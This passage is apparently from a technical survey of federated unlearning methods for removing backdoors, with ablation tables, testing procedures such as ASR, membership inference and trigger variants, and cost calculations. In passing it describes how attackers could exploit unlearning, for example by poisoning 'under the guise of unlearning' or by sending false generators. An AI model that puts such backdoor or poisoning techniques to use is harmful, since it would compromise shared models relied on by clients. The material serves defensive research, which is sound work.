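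The technique comes from multi-task learning, where it is known as PCGrad. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) applies it to each module of a language model separately, so that a conflict in one module does not change the step in the others. The projected step can also be zero, as it would be if g_f were (2, 2) and so lay entirely along g_r. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) identifies this alignment as the only case in which the step vanishes, and finds that projection rarely stops forgetting in practice.

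Projection should work fairly well for removing backdoors. The attacker's correctly labelled digits look like everyone else's, so raising the loss on them conflicts with preserving performance on the other clients' data, and projection removes much of that part of the step. No honest client has images with the trigger, so projection should leave more of the part that acts against the trigger. The exception is a backdoor that shares neurons with the normal task, which was also a problem for pruning.

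### FedOSD: projecting against every remaining client

FedOSD first replaces the unbounded loss, so that the removed client minimises −log(1 − p/2) instead of maximising −log p. The new loss falls from 0.69 at p = 1 to zero at p = 0. Its slope stays between 0.5 and 1, whereas the slope of −log p has a magnitude of 100 at p = 0.01.

In each removal round, every client computes a gradient on the current model, and the removed client uses the new loss. The server then looks for a direction that is orthogonal to every remaining client's gradient and as close as possible to the step given by the removed client's gradient. It scales this direction to the length of the removed client's gradient. In the two-weight example, this would lengthen (1, −1) to about (2.2, −2.2), which recovers some of the speed lost in the projection. With only two weights, a second remaining client would usually leave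 no orthogonal direction, but a network has far more weights than there are clients.

FedOSD also uses projection during recovery. If a remaining client's update would move the model back towards the original, backdoored one, the client removes that part of the update before sending it.

Pan and colleagues changed one part at a time to test what each contributes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, both in percent, after removal but before recovery. Each client had five of the ten classes.

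| Version | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before removal | 86.9 / 95.7 | 65.8 / 75.4 |
| Full FedOSD | 80.6 / 0.0 | 60.2 / 0.0 |
| Ordinary gradient ascent instead of the new loss | 16.3 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 |
| No projection | 31.7 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 0.0 |
| Random choice among the orthogonal directions | 69.3 / 4.6 | 56.6 / 0.9 |
| Direction that also improves the kept data | 88.6 / 83.5 | 69.7 / 33.1 |

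The last row shows that the server's rule for accepting steps can be too strict. When the server accepted only steps that also lowered the remaining clients' loss, accuracy rose but much of the backdoor stayed. Without the projection during recovery, the ASR after recovery was 24% on Fashion-MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 2% for the full method.

*HermesHFL* (2026) tested FedOSD on text, with a client whose 200 training examples all contained a repeated nonsense word. The ASR fell from 97% to zero in the removal round and stayed below 1% for the next three rounds. The other removal strategies all did about as well, so the test was probably too easy to reveal differences between them.

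### FedCARE: generated data in place of the other clients

FedOSD needs gradients from the remaining clients in every removal round. FedCARE, by Li and colleagues, uses generated data instead. The server trains a small generator, using only the global model, to produce images that the model assigns to each class. It then sends the generator to the removed client, which calculates g_r from the generated images and g_f from its own data. The client projects g_f only when the two conflict, takes several ascent steps, and returns the model.

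During recovery, the remaining clients freeze the feature extractor and train only the final classification layers. The server removes any part of their combined update that would move those layers back towards their old weights. Li and colleagues report an attack success rate of zero after recovery on CIFAR-10.

Without the projection, the attack success rate (ASR) was still zero, but accuracy on the kept data fell from 81.3% to 77.2%. The projection therefore protected accuracy but wasn't needed to remove the backdoor. The generator mattered more for security, since changing only its type of normalisation left an ASR of 33.5%.

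One possible reason is that the server derives the generator from a backdoored model. Such a model readily classifies an image of a "9" with a white square as a nine, so the generated nines might contain traces of the trigger. The projection would then preserve the backdoor as if it were part of the normal task. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Other methods balance forgetting the unwanted data against retaining the rest, without projecting at the removed client. In *f-FUM*, clients alternate between two phases. They first push the model's predictions on the data to forget away from the original model's predictions, then train on the data to keep. With ten clients and CIFAR-100, this reduced the ASR from 77.2% to between 1.0% and 2.2%, depending on how the method measured the difference between predictions. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 48.2% to about 49%. In a small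 demonstration in the same paper, the model misclassified clean examples when clients skipped the second phase.

Nguyen, Hansaja and colleagues (2026), in *Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning via On-server Gradient Conflict Mitigation*, note that a removed client normally has no access to the data the model should keep, so it cannot balance removing its own contribution against preserving the others'. Their method, FOUL, has the server combine gradients so that the result aligns with the remaining clients' gradients and opposes the removed client's. Clients have to prepare for this during training by separating features that hold for all clients from features specific to one client's data. The removal then changes only the client-specific features.

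### Why an attacker cannot be relied on to unlearn

Constrained ascent, FedOSD and FedCARE depend on the removed client using its triggered images honestly. An attacker could use clean images instead without the server being able to tell. In their 2024 survey, Romandini and colleagues warn that a malicious participant could also send false values that make the model forget a different category.

The risk is greatest in constrained ascent, because the server adopts the removed client's model as the new global model. The server doesn't average this model with others, so the attacker can carry out model replacement without scaling up its update. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes this risk as poisoning "under the guise of unlearning".

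Checking the distance limit would not help. Rearranging the formula for the reference model gives

w̄ − w_ref = (wᵢ − w_ref) / N

so with ten clients, the backdoored global model is ten times closer to w_ref than the attacker's own model is. The attacker could return the global model unchanged and would almost certainly pass. Its clean accuracy would look excellent.

Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let a participant prove it ran an agreed computation without revealing its data. These are only a partial solution because they require a lot of computation for large models and would have to tie the proof to the data the client used in training. Otherwise, an attacker could correctly run the algorithm on harmless images. Testing the finished model takes less computation, but it cannot prove that the client followed the procedure.

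These methods are therefore better suited to a hospital that wants to leave the federation, or to an honest client that discovers someone has tampered with its data. The honest client has the triggered images and a reason to use them properly.

### FAUN: turning the attacker's last updates against it

If the server has identified the attackers and kept their recent updates, it can do the corrective work without their help. FAUN, the method that Zhao and colleagues compared with FedRecover and FedEraser, needs only the last ten updates from each malicious client and a small clean set of proxy data. Its removal rounds work as follows:

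1. For each malicious client i, the server averages the stored updates to get ḡᵢ. Averaging smooths out differences between rounds and leaves the direction in which the client kept pushing.
2. The server looks for a small change δᵢ that makes this direction as harmful as possible on the proxy data.
3. It adds the two together and averages the results over all the malicious clients.
4. It moves the model in the opposite direction, and in the same round applies the honest clients' ordinary updates.
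5. After ten such rounds, it stops using the malicious updates and continues ordinary training with the honest clients.

In this method an update is a gradient, which the server subtracts in ordinary training. Step 2 is therefore

δᵢ = argmax L(w − ḡᵢ − δ; proxy data), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the loss, w is the current model, and ε limits the size of the change. The server searches for δᵢ with 30 small ascent steps and repeats the search in every removal round, because the model has moved.

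The printed equation for step 4 appears to have the wrong sign. It subtracts ḡᵢ + δᵢ, which would repeat the attackers' contribution and move the model towards the high loss found in step 2. Cancelling a gradient that the server subtracted during training requires adding it back. The paper's description of the method and its good results are consistent with a plus sign.

The main tests again used IID data and 20 clients, 6 of them malicious. The triggers were a white square on MNIST, a red "X" on CIFAR-10 and a rare word in AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories. Each cell gives ASR and then clean accuracy, in percent.

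| Dataset | Backdoored | After FAUN | Retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.8 / 97.8 | 0.5 / 97.3 | 0.3 / 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.2 / 83.9 | 1.3 / 84.4 | 0.2 / 84.5 |
| AG News | 44.2 / 88.6 | 2.7 / 90.2 | 0.7 / 90.3 |

FAUN took 50 rounds in total, while retraining took 200. Two rounds with the malicious updates brought the ASR below 10%, and eight or more brought it below 1%. The ASR stayed below 3% when Zhao and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients and used non-IID data. In the separate test with an attack on general accuracy, membership inference on the malicious clients' data succeeded 51.9% of the time.

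Zhao and colleagues do not report results for a version without step 2, so it is unclear how much the search for the worst direction helps beyond reversing the average update. Like FedUP-pruning, FAUN would work less well against attackers who trained honestly in the last rounds or whom the detector missed.

### SCRUB-FL: imitating a trigger nobody has identified

SCRUB-FL, proposed by Wehbi and colleagues, is for an operator who knows neither the trigger nor the attackers when training ends. The operator must install it before training begins because it gathers information about suspicious images in every round.

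Each client uses its model to compute features for the images in each class. It flags images whose features lie unusually far along the direction in which the class's features vary most. It also splits each class into two clusters by these features and flags the smaller one. Triggered images tend to stand out in both tests because they share a pattern that other images in the class lack. The client then trains a small generator to produce images like the flagged ones and sends the generator's weights to the server with its ordinary update. The server averages the generators, as it does the models.

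After training, the server uses the averaged generator to make 1,000 images and trains the global model on two losses at once:

L_forget = average of H(f(x), u) over the generated images x

L_preserve = average of H(f(x), y) over clean images x with labels y

L = 3 · L_forget + L_preserve

Here f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, H is cross-entropy, and u gives every class the same probability. If a ten-class model gives a generated image 91% for "9" and 1% for each other digit, its forgetting loss is 4.15. If it gave every digit 10%, the loss would be 2.30, the lowest possible value. Training therefore pushes the model's predictions on suspicious images toward equal probabilities, while the second loss keeps its predictions on clean images correct. The factor of 3 keeps the second loss from outweighing the first.

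Wehbi and colleagues tested SCRUB-FL in the same simulation as Fine-Pruning, with 20% to 40% of clients malicious. The attacks used one trigger with one target, several triggers with different targets, or several triggers that work only together. Each cell shows average clean accuracy, then average ASR, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 81.7 / 98.4 | 96.2 / 99.1 |
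| FLAME | 57.0 / 67.9 | 65.2 / 47.2 |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.0 / 12.7 | 37.3 / 8.6 |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9 / 4.0 | 91.2 / 3.9 |

The figures in the paper's abstract, an ASR "as low as 3.88%" and accuracy above 91%, are the averages for traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was between 3.4% and 5.1% in all nine combinations of attack and share of malicious clients, so a larger share made little difference. SCRUB-FL lowered clean accuracy by four to five points, far less than Fine-Pruning did on the traffic signs.

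### What SCRUB-FL takes on trust

No honest client has seen the trigger, so any information about it in the averaged generator must come from the attackers. Wehbi and colleagues assume that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the detection and generator training. The detector runs on the client's own device, which weakens their argument that clients cannot see which images it flags. An attacker who can scale up its model update can also send a generator trained on ordinary images, which could leave the server with nothing that resembles the trigger.

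A false generator might also harm the model. If attackers sent one that produced stop signs, the server would train the model to be unsure about stop signs, though the clean images would partly counteract this. Because the server uses a plain average, attackers could also scale up their generator weights, much as they do in model replacement. Wehbi and colleagues assume an honest majority and do not test an attacker who tampers with the generators.

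The clustering step always flags the smaller of two groups, so even when every client follows the protocol, a client with clean data sends a generator trained on some of its less typical images. Honest clients therefore add noise to the generated images, and the experiments do not measure how closely those images resemble the trigger.

Switching off either of the two detection tests gives some idea of how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, the ASR then rose in most cases but never exceeded 10%. One set of accuracy figures is unreliable, because the accuracy in one case without the first test is 38% in the text but 69% in the table. Neither ablation replaced the generated images with random ones or trained on the clean images alone, so it is unclear how much of the removal depends on imitating the trigger.

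The server also needs clean, labelled images for the second loss. Wehbi and colleagues say at one point that SCRUB-FL works without clean data at the server, but their experiments used 500 labelled images from the test set. If the final accuracy figures include those images, this inflates them only slightly, by about one point at most on CIFAR-10. The images also matched the test data perfectly, which is a more practical concern because a real server would have to collect its own. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, 500 images means only about 12 of each.

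A few triggered images in the labelled data used for corrective training would probably do less harm than in distillation, because the labels do not come from a backdoored teacher. Training on a "1" with a white square weakens the backdoor if a person has labelled it as a "1".

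## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

A low attack success rate (ASR) after removal is not enough to show that the backdoor is gone, because a model that no longer works also has a low ASR, and some backdoors return when training resumes. An operator therefore needs several measurements and a retrained reference model to compare them with.

### The test procedure

The operator first has to choose which version of the repaired model to test. *f-FUM* saved several versions of each model during removal, chose the one with the highest clean accuracy on a separate validation set, and took all other measurements on that version. Choosing the version with the lowest ASR would make a method look better than it is, because an operator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't make the same choice.

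The tests then run in this order, on images that nobody used for training or removal:

1. Measure clean accuracy, overall and for each class.
2. Add the trigger to images from every class except the attacker's target, and measure ASR.
3. Score the same triggered images against their true labels.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the backdoored model from before the removal. If its ASR is low, the test images are faulty.
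5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on several retrained reference models, each trained with a different random seed.

Step 2 leaves out images from the target class because they would give even a perfect model an ASR above zero, as in the test of Crab.

Step 3 can detect a failure that ASR misses. In this invented example, the attacker wants the model to read a "1" with a white square as a "9". Each row shows how a model labels the triggered images.

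| Model | Labelled "9" (ASR, %) | Labelled "1" (correct, %) | Labelled anything else (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Repair A | 1 | 97 | 2 |
| Repair B | 1 | 45 | 54 |

Both repairs have the same ASR, but after repair B the square still makes the model wrong more than half the time. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign may not care which other sign the model predicts. Step 3 also works for backdoors that cause errors without a target label, where ASR does not apply.

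Testing on more images also makes the measured ASR more precise. An ASR of 4% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 images and about 4 points with 100. If the attack never succeeds in 100 images, the true rate could still be 3%.

An operator who can retrain the full model several times doesn't need a removal method, so step 5 is more practical as a rehearsal. The operator trains a smaller federated model on public data, plants a backdoor, removes it with the chosen method, and compares the result with retraining. The operator should repeat the whole process, including the original training, with each seed. The published averages for *f-FUM* cover three runs of the removal, but all three started from the same backdoored model, so their spread doesn't show how much the result depends on the original training.

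For the real model, the operator can replace the reference with a count that takes less work, of how often the repaired model gives the attacker's label to the same images without the trigger. If it labels 4% of them "9" both with and without the square, the square doesn't affect how often the model gives that label.

### A useless model can have an ASR of zero

In the clearest example, the server rebuilds the model by replaying the remaining clients' stored updates, without correcting them or collecting new ones. Wang and colleagues tried this on MNIST after removing 20 malicious clients out of 100.

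| Rule for combining updates | Error rate after replay (%) | Error rate after retraining (%) | ASR after either (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 85 | 5 | 0 |
| Median | 89 | 6 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86 | 6 | 0 |

Replay did as well as retraining on attack success rate (ASR), but the replayed models had learned almost nothing, because their error rates were close to the 90% expected from guessing at random among ten digits. Only the FedAvg model had a working backdoor to begin with, since the attack had already failed under the other two aggregation rules.

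Attack success rate (ASR) is informative only when the model still classifies ordinary images well. If the attacker's target is "9", a model that labels every image "3" has an ASR of zero, and one that labels every image "9" has an ASR of 100%, but the trigger has no effect on either model.

Less severe damage to a model can also make its ASR misleadingly low. In the CIFAR-100 experiments for *f-FUM*, where one of five clients was malicious, NoT reduced the ASR to 0.6%, while one version of f-FUM reduced it to 5.8%. But clean accuracy was 44.4% after NoT and 50.1% after f-FUM. With 100 classes, a damaged model may rarely predict the attacker's target simply because it makes so many other errors.

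For this reason, the *f-FUM* paper compares methods on its other datasets by clean accuracy instead of ASR. But a backdoored model can have excellent clean accuracy, so both measures are needed.

### Matching the reference rather than reaching zero

After the backdoor is removed, the model's attack success rate (ASR) should match the reference model's. That rate can be above zero because ordinary errors sometimes match the attacker's label, as they did in the models that Wu and colleagues retrained. It was zero in other experiments, including the CIFAR-10 test by Li and colleagues, so an operator cannot use a reference value from a different setup.

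Aiming for an ASR of zero can make the model less accurate. Wu and colleagues' film-review model has only two labels, and a model retrained without the attacker wrongly gives the attacker's label to about one in eleven triggered reviews. A removal method could eliminate those errors by making the model avoid that label whenever a review is ambiguous, but the model would then misjudge more reviews that deserve it. An ASR well below the reference is therefore a reason to check the target class in step 1.

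A retrained model is also needed as a reference when a trigger works without poisoning, as some optimised triggers do. Comparing results with and without the trigger takes less compute, but would wrongly suggest that some of the backdoor remained. The trigger would also work on a model retrained without the client, which would show that removing the client could not have helped.

### What a planted backdoor says about ordinary data

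Many studies of client removal test their method by planting a backdoor in the departing client's data, even when the method is meant for honest clients. No other client has images with the trigger, so an attack success rate (ASR) well above the reference is strong evidence that part of the departing client's contribution remains.

A low attack success rate (ASR) is much weaker evidence that the rest of the client's contribution is gone than that the backdoor is gone. Thousands of triggered images may share one pattern and one label, and the model learns a single rule from them. An unlearning method can break that rule without affecting what the model learned from, for example, individual hospital records, which share no such rule.

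Removing one backdoor does not reliably show that another is gone. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) studied retrievers, models that choose documents for an AI system to read before it answers a question. They tried to clean a backdoored retriever by planting a second backdoor and training the model to unlearn it, hoping the original would disappear too. On 512 training examples, the second backdoor's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor still worked. An operator who plants a test backdoor in a model that already has a real one could therefore remove the test backdoor completely and still have the real one.

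### Membership inference

Membership inference can reveal traces of ordinary records. A simple version uses the loss. Models usually have a lower loss on records they trained on, so the tester chooses a cut-off and classes every record below it as a member of the training data. The score is

½ × (share of removed records classed as members + share of unseen records classed as non-members)

If the test classifies 60% of the removed records as members and 52% of the unseen records as non-members, its score is 56%, compared with 50% for guessing.

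Li and colleagues measured ASR and membership inference after removing one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 model with strongly non-IID data. The membership scores come from a separate run in which the client had no backdoor. The table includes two methods not described so far: FedSE, which divides clients into isolated groups, and MoDe, which uses distillation from randomly degraded models.

| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy in the ASR test (%) | Membership inference (%) |
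| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 0.0 | 80.0 | 50.3 |
| FedCARE | 0.0 | 79.4 | 50.4 |
| FedOSD | 0.0 | 79.3 | 54.1 |
| FedSE | 8.7 | 62.7 | 63.5 |
| FedEraser | 12.6 | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| MoDe | 25.9 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| NoT | 38.6 | 77.7 | 57.4 |

The methods rank differently on the two tests. FedSE left a much lower ASR than NoT but a higher membership score. FedOSD removed the backdoor completely but did not quite reach the reference's membership score. FedCARE did best on both tests, in a comparison run by its developers.

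Membership inference shares ASR's main weakness: a broken model can pass. In *f-FUM*'s Fashion-MNIST test with five clients, NoT had a membership score of 51.3%, almost the same as guessing, but it had also reduced clean accuracy from about 81% to 39%. A model that does badly on every image is unlikely to treat the removed client's images differently. Even for a working model, a score near 50% shows only that one attack failed, and a stronger attack might succeed.

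A score of 50% is not always the right target either. Ding, Huang and Dong (2026), in *When Unlearning Fails*, studied robots that train a shared control model. They measured how often a removed recording had a lower loss than an unseen one, where 0.5 means that neither tends to have the lower loss. In one test, a clean model never influenced by the removed recordings scored 0.32, presumably because those recordings were harder than the ones used for comparison. A repaired model that scored 0.5 would look perfect, even though its losses on the removed recordings would be lower, relative to the unseen ones, than the clean model's. The clean model's score is therefore a better target than 0.5, which the paper treats as ideal. The same problem can arise whenever a client's data differ from the test data, as they usually do in federated learning.

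### Testing the records a model memorised

Averages over all of a client's records can also hide a failure. Because Wei and colleagues want unlearning to remove only what the model memorised, they look for the unusual records that it could learn only from the removed client. They give each removed record a memorisation score:

score = (probability that the original model classifies it correctly) − (average probability that retrained models do)

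Suppose the original model correctly classifies a blurred photograph of a lamp, but only one of three retrained models does. The photograph's score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A clear photograph that all four models classify correctly scores zero. The tester groups the removed client's records by score and compares the repaired model's accuracy with the reference's in each group.

Wei and colleagues ran this test with ten clients, one of which left. The table shows results for non-IID CIFAR-100 data.

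| Model | Accuracy on all removed records (%) | On the 5% with the highest scores (%) | On the 80% with the lowest scores (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 61.3 | 21.7 | 65.3 |
| FedMemPrune | 60.4 | 27.3 | 63.4 |
| FedOSD | 61.5 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| NoT | 63.4 | 47.0 | 64.7 |
| Constrained ascent | 64.1 | 50.9 | 64.2 |

FedOSD's accuracy on all the removed records was within 0.23 percentage points of the retrained model's, closer than any other method in the table, but on the most memorised 5% it was 34 points higher. The gap was larger on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, where FedOSD classified 74% of the most memorised records correctly and the retrained model 12%. Li and colleagues found an ASR of zero after FedOSD on the same dataset, with the same type of network and number of clients. Their data were more unevenly distributed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a method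 can remove a backdoor completely while leaving much of what the model memorised.

The test depends on several retrained models, so it too belongs in a rehearsal. Wei and colleagues used three, and the retrained accuracy on the most memorised CIFAR-100 records had a standard deviation of 9 points, compared with 0.3 points on all removed records. The test is also biased if the same retrained models both sort the records and supply the reference accuracy. Records get high memorisation scores partly because those models happened to get them wrong, so the reference accuracy will be lower than a newly retrained model's, and every removal method will seem to have forgotten too little. Using a separate set of retrained models for each purpose would avoid this.

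That bias could explain part of the gap between FedOSD and retraining, but not why FedMemPrune came much closer to retraining on the same records. Wei and colleagues developed FedMemPrune specifically to remove what this test measures.

The theoretical case for the test is less secure than the test itself. Wei and colleagues distinguish between what the model could learn only from the removed client and what it could also learn from other clients. They ignore what it could learn only from the two combined, assuming that the loss function is smooth. The measured comparison with retrained models does not rely on this assumption.

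### Conflicting results for NoT

Researchers disagree about whether NoT, which negates one layer and then fine-tunes the model, removes backdoors. Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 38.6% after applying NoT, while Romandini and colleagues, who developed FedUP-pruning, reported that NoT worked.

| Study | Dataset | What the researchers removed | Result after NoT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
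| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | 1 of 10 clients | ASR of 38.6% |
| Romandini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 30% of the clients | Backdoor removed, after 5 to 20 recovery rounds |
| *f-FUM* | CIFAR-100 | 1 of 5 clients | ASR of 0.6% |
| *f-FUM* | CIFAR-100 | 1 of 10 clients | ASR of 0.4% |
| *f-FUM* | CIFAR-100 | 10% of the data of each of 5 clients | ASR of 34.3% |
| Khalil and colleagues | Caltech-101 | 1 of 10 clients | 15.6% accuracy on the client's data, against 15.7% after retraining |

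Li et al. and Romandini et al. both used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the network and dataset do not explain the disagreement. Romandini et al. used a slightly different measure, accuracy on the attackers' own poisoned images, but a backdoor that worked on 39% of triggered inputs should have shown up in that test too.

The number of attackers is a more promising explanation, but the client-removal results for *f-FUM* count against it, because NoT was effective there with a single attacker among ten clients. Those results are doubtful, since NoT also lowered clean accuracy, but damage to the model can't fully explain them. When each client deleted a tenth of its data, NoT left the model with only 38.6% clean accuracy, yet the ASR was still 34.3%.

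A short recovery also seems unlikely to be the cause, because NoT ran for about half as long as full retraining in the test by Li and colleagues.

The most plausible remaining cause is the distribution of the data. Li and colleagues divided the images among clients using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to create non-IID data. Their concentration parameter of 0.1 makes the split very uneven and leaves most clients with only a few classes. NoT depends on the remaining clients to retrain the later layers, and clients with so few classes may do this poorly. With constrained ascent, much more of the backdoor also returned on non-IID data than on IID data.

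The researchers may also have implemented NoT differently. ResNet-18 has a normalisation layer after its first convolution, and Khalil and colleagues found that negating both cancels the edit. This is easy to check, because accuracy should collapse immediately after the negation if the edit has worked.

To settle the question, someone would have to apply NoT to the same backdoored model several times, varying only how unevenly the data are distributed, and measure ASR after every recovery round. Until then, an operator whose clients have very different data should test NoT on similar data before relying on it.

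### Further training on clean data

All the tests so far measure the model at one moment, but a federated model usually continues training after the removal. The operator should therefore train a copy with the honest clients for many more rounds and measure ASR at regular intervals. The reference model should go through the same training.

Li and colleagues switched off FedCARE's two restrictions on recovery (the frozen feature extractor and the server's filter) on CIFAR-10 and measured what came back.

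| Recovery | ASR (%) | Accuracy on kept data (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, no restrictions | 45.8 | 81.7 |
| Server filter only | 29.6 | 82.7 |
| Frozen feature extractor only | 20.7 | 81.2 |
| Both restrictions | 0.0 | 81.3 |

The remaining clients had no triggered images, yet ordinary recovery brought the ASR to almost 46%. Accuracy was nearly the same in all four cases, so it would have given no warning. (The paper's text gives 36.6% instead of 29.6% for the server filter alone, but the order of the results is the same either way.)

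The zero in the last row applies while the restrictions are in force. The first row suggests the backdoor might return if the federation later resumes ordinary training of the whole network. The test should therefore continue well beyond the recovery phase, under the conditions in which the model will train.

Li and colleagues also describe a warning sign that an operator can check without knowing the trigger. Let θ be the weights before removal, θ* the weights just after it, and Δ the change made during recovery. The model is moving back towards its old state if

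Δ · (θ − θ*) > 0

Suppose a model has two weights, θ is (1, 1), θ* is (0, 0) and recovery changes the weights by (0.3, −0.1). The dot product of this change with θ − θ* is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the model has moved partly back toward θ. This does not prove that the backdoor is returning, because removal also damages useful weights, and repairing them can move the model in the same direction. A large positive value is a reason to measure ASR again.

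A backdoor can also outlast further training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored retriever on 27,500 clean examples, with or without first pruning the 30% of weights with the smallest magnitudes. They scored the final answers with F1, which here measures how closely an answer's words match the correct ones. HotpotQA and TriviaQA are sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Treatment | HotpotQA, clean and triggered F1 (%) | TriviaQA, clean and triggered F1 (%) |
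| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.0 and 25.6 | 72.4 and 46.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 55.5 and 25.5 | 70.6 and 47.5 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 and 25.5 | 71.7 and 47.6 |

After treatment, the trigger still lowered F1 by 23 to 30 points, about as much as before. Fine-tuning for longer, up to 30 passes over the data, did not consistently help. Unlike a federated client, the attacker in this study controlled the retriever's entire training, so the backdoor may have been unusually durable. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on long clean training alone to remove a backdoor.

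### When later data bring the behaviour back

Even a retrained model can regain deleted behaviour if the remaining clients' data already reflect it. Ding and colleagues found this with their robots, which save recordings of successful attempts as new training data. If the shared model had learned a behaviour from the deleted data, other robots' recordings would already contain it.

The researchers deleted selected recordings, all of one client's data, or all recordings of one task, then tracked the system for eight more rounds. No one had planted a backdoor. For each round, they divided the success rate of the deleted behaviour by its rate before deletion. They then averaged the results, so 0 means that the behaviour did not return and 1 means that it returned completely. The clean reference was trained without the deleted data or anything collected by a model trained on that data. MUTE,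 the researchers' own method, also withholds suspect recordings from training. The results are for the smaller of two robot models.

| Deleted data | Retrained on the remaining data | Clean reference | MUTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected recordings | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| One client | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One task | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After one client's data was deleted, the behaviour returned in the retrained model within one round. The recordings were clearly responsible, because the score for a deleted task was still 0.99 when the retrained system kept only 20% of the recordings shaped by the deleted data.

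The first row is another case where the goal is not zero. The clean reference scored 0.62, presumably because other recordings taught the same behaviour, so MUTE's 0.32 may mean that it removed too much.

MUTE scores recordings by how much the deleted data probably influenced them, but in one test these scores identified affected recordings hardly better than chance. The method still succeeded because its cut-off was strict enough to withhold almost every recording made after the deleted data entered training.

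None of this matters for a digit classifier trained on fixed images, but it does matter if clients train on the model's own outputs, for instance by accepting its labels for new photographs. The backdoored model may then have mislabelled images on honest clients' devices, and retraining on those images would teach the backdoor again. A reference for such a system has to exclude data that the backdoored model helped to create.

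### Brief exposure to the trigger

The operator can also test how easily an attacker could restore the backdoor, which clean training cannot show. The operator trains a copy of the repaired model on a small number of triggered images with the attacker's label, mixed with ordinary images, and counts the training steps until the attack success rate (ASR) passes a chosen level, such as 50%. To compare the step counts, the operator trains the retrained reference on the same images in the same order.

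If the repaired model reaches 50% after 5 steps and the reference takes 40, the removal has left something in the weights that makes the backdoor easier to relearn. If both take about 40 steps, there is no sign of such a remnant. Reaching 50% is not a failure in itself, because any model will learn a backdoor if it is trained on enough triggered images.

Lee, Foote and colleagues used the same kind of test when they retrained language models on Korean. Testing for a backdoor this way puts the backdoor back, so the operator has to run the test on an isolated copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards.

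### Variants of the trigger

Some removal methods train on the exact trigger, so a model could learn to ignore a 3×3 white square in one corner while still responding to similar triggers. The operator should therefore repeat steps 2 and 3 while varying the square's position, size and brightness. For a text model, the equivalent is to move the trigger sentence or change a few of its words.

The reference model should also be tested on every variant, because a larger square may cover part of a digit and cause any model to make more mistakes. The test is therefore whether the repaired model outputs the attacker's label more often than the reference does.

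Variants should include combinations when several attackers may have worked together, as in the split-trigger test by Wu and colleagues.

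## Measuring the cost of removal

The main reason to choose another removal method over retraining is its lower cost. Researchers measure cost in several ways, and different people pay.

| Cost | Usual measure | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds | Training rounds after the removal starts | Remaining clients, who must stay reachable |
| Client computation | Device time, energy, or share of training avoided | Clients |
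| Data transmitted | MB per round or GB in total | Clients and the operator |
| Server time | Seconds | The operator |
| Floating-point operations | Number of arithmetic steps, whatever the hardware | Whoever does the training |
| Storage during training | MB or GB | The operator, even if no attack ever happens |
| Unavailability | Hours until a tested model is back in use | Everyone who relies on the model |

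Romandini and colleagues point out that nobody can safely use the compromised model while retraining runs. The wait also includes finding the attacker and testing the repair, so it is longer than the removal itself.

A round usually ends only when its slowest client has finished. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Unlearning Over Wireless Networks*, therefore define the time for the whole removal as

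T = max over clients k of J · (τₖ + tₖ)

where J is the number of rounds, τₖ is the time client k spends computing in each round, and tₖ is its upload time. Suppose removal takes 20 rounds, nine clients need 2 minutes per round and the tenth needs 10. The removal takes 200 minutes instead of 40. The slow client could run its processor faster, but in this model the energy for computation grows with the square of the processor's speed, so halving the computing time takes four times the energy.

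When the clients are phones, the wait for the next round may matter more than either. If the phones can join only three rounds a day, 20 rounds take about a week.

A removal method can do well on one measure and poorly on another. FedRecover cut clients' work by 88% in its original tests, but it needs a full history of updates, and it took longer than retraining when Zhao and colleagues timed it. Subtraction with distillation requires no work from clients after training, but the operator has to find proxy data.

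### A storage calculation

Wang and colleagues stored up to 200 GB for UnlearnGuard, with 100 clients and 2,000 rounds on MNIST. Storage for a full history grows with the number of weights times the number of clients times the number of rounds. Keeping one running sum per client removes the last factor:

- 100 clients × 2,000 rounds = 200,000 updates
- 200 GB / 200,000 updates = 1 MB per update
- 100 running sums × 1 MB = 0.1 GB

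The calculation assumes that the sums and the updates use the same number of bytes per weight. At 4 bytes, 1 MB holds 250,000 weights. If the server used 8-byte numbers for the sums to limit rounding errors over 2,000 additions, it would need 0.2 GB. The calculation also leaves out the stored global models, which take up about 1% of the total.

By the same arithmetic, each update for ResNet-18, which has about 11.3 million weights, takes up 45 MB. A full history would take up about 9 TB, and the running sums 4.5 GB. But UnlearnGuard and FedRecover cannot use the running sums, because they correct each round's updates separately.

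### Recovery rounds and storage

Romandini and colleagues compared FedUP-pruning with NoT and FedEraser for removing one honest client out of ten from a small network trained on IID CIFAR-10 data.

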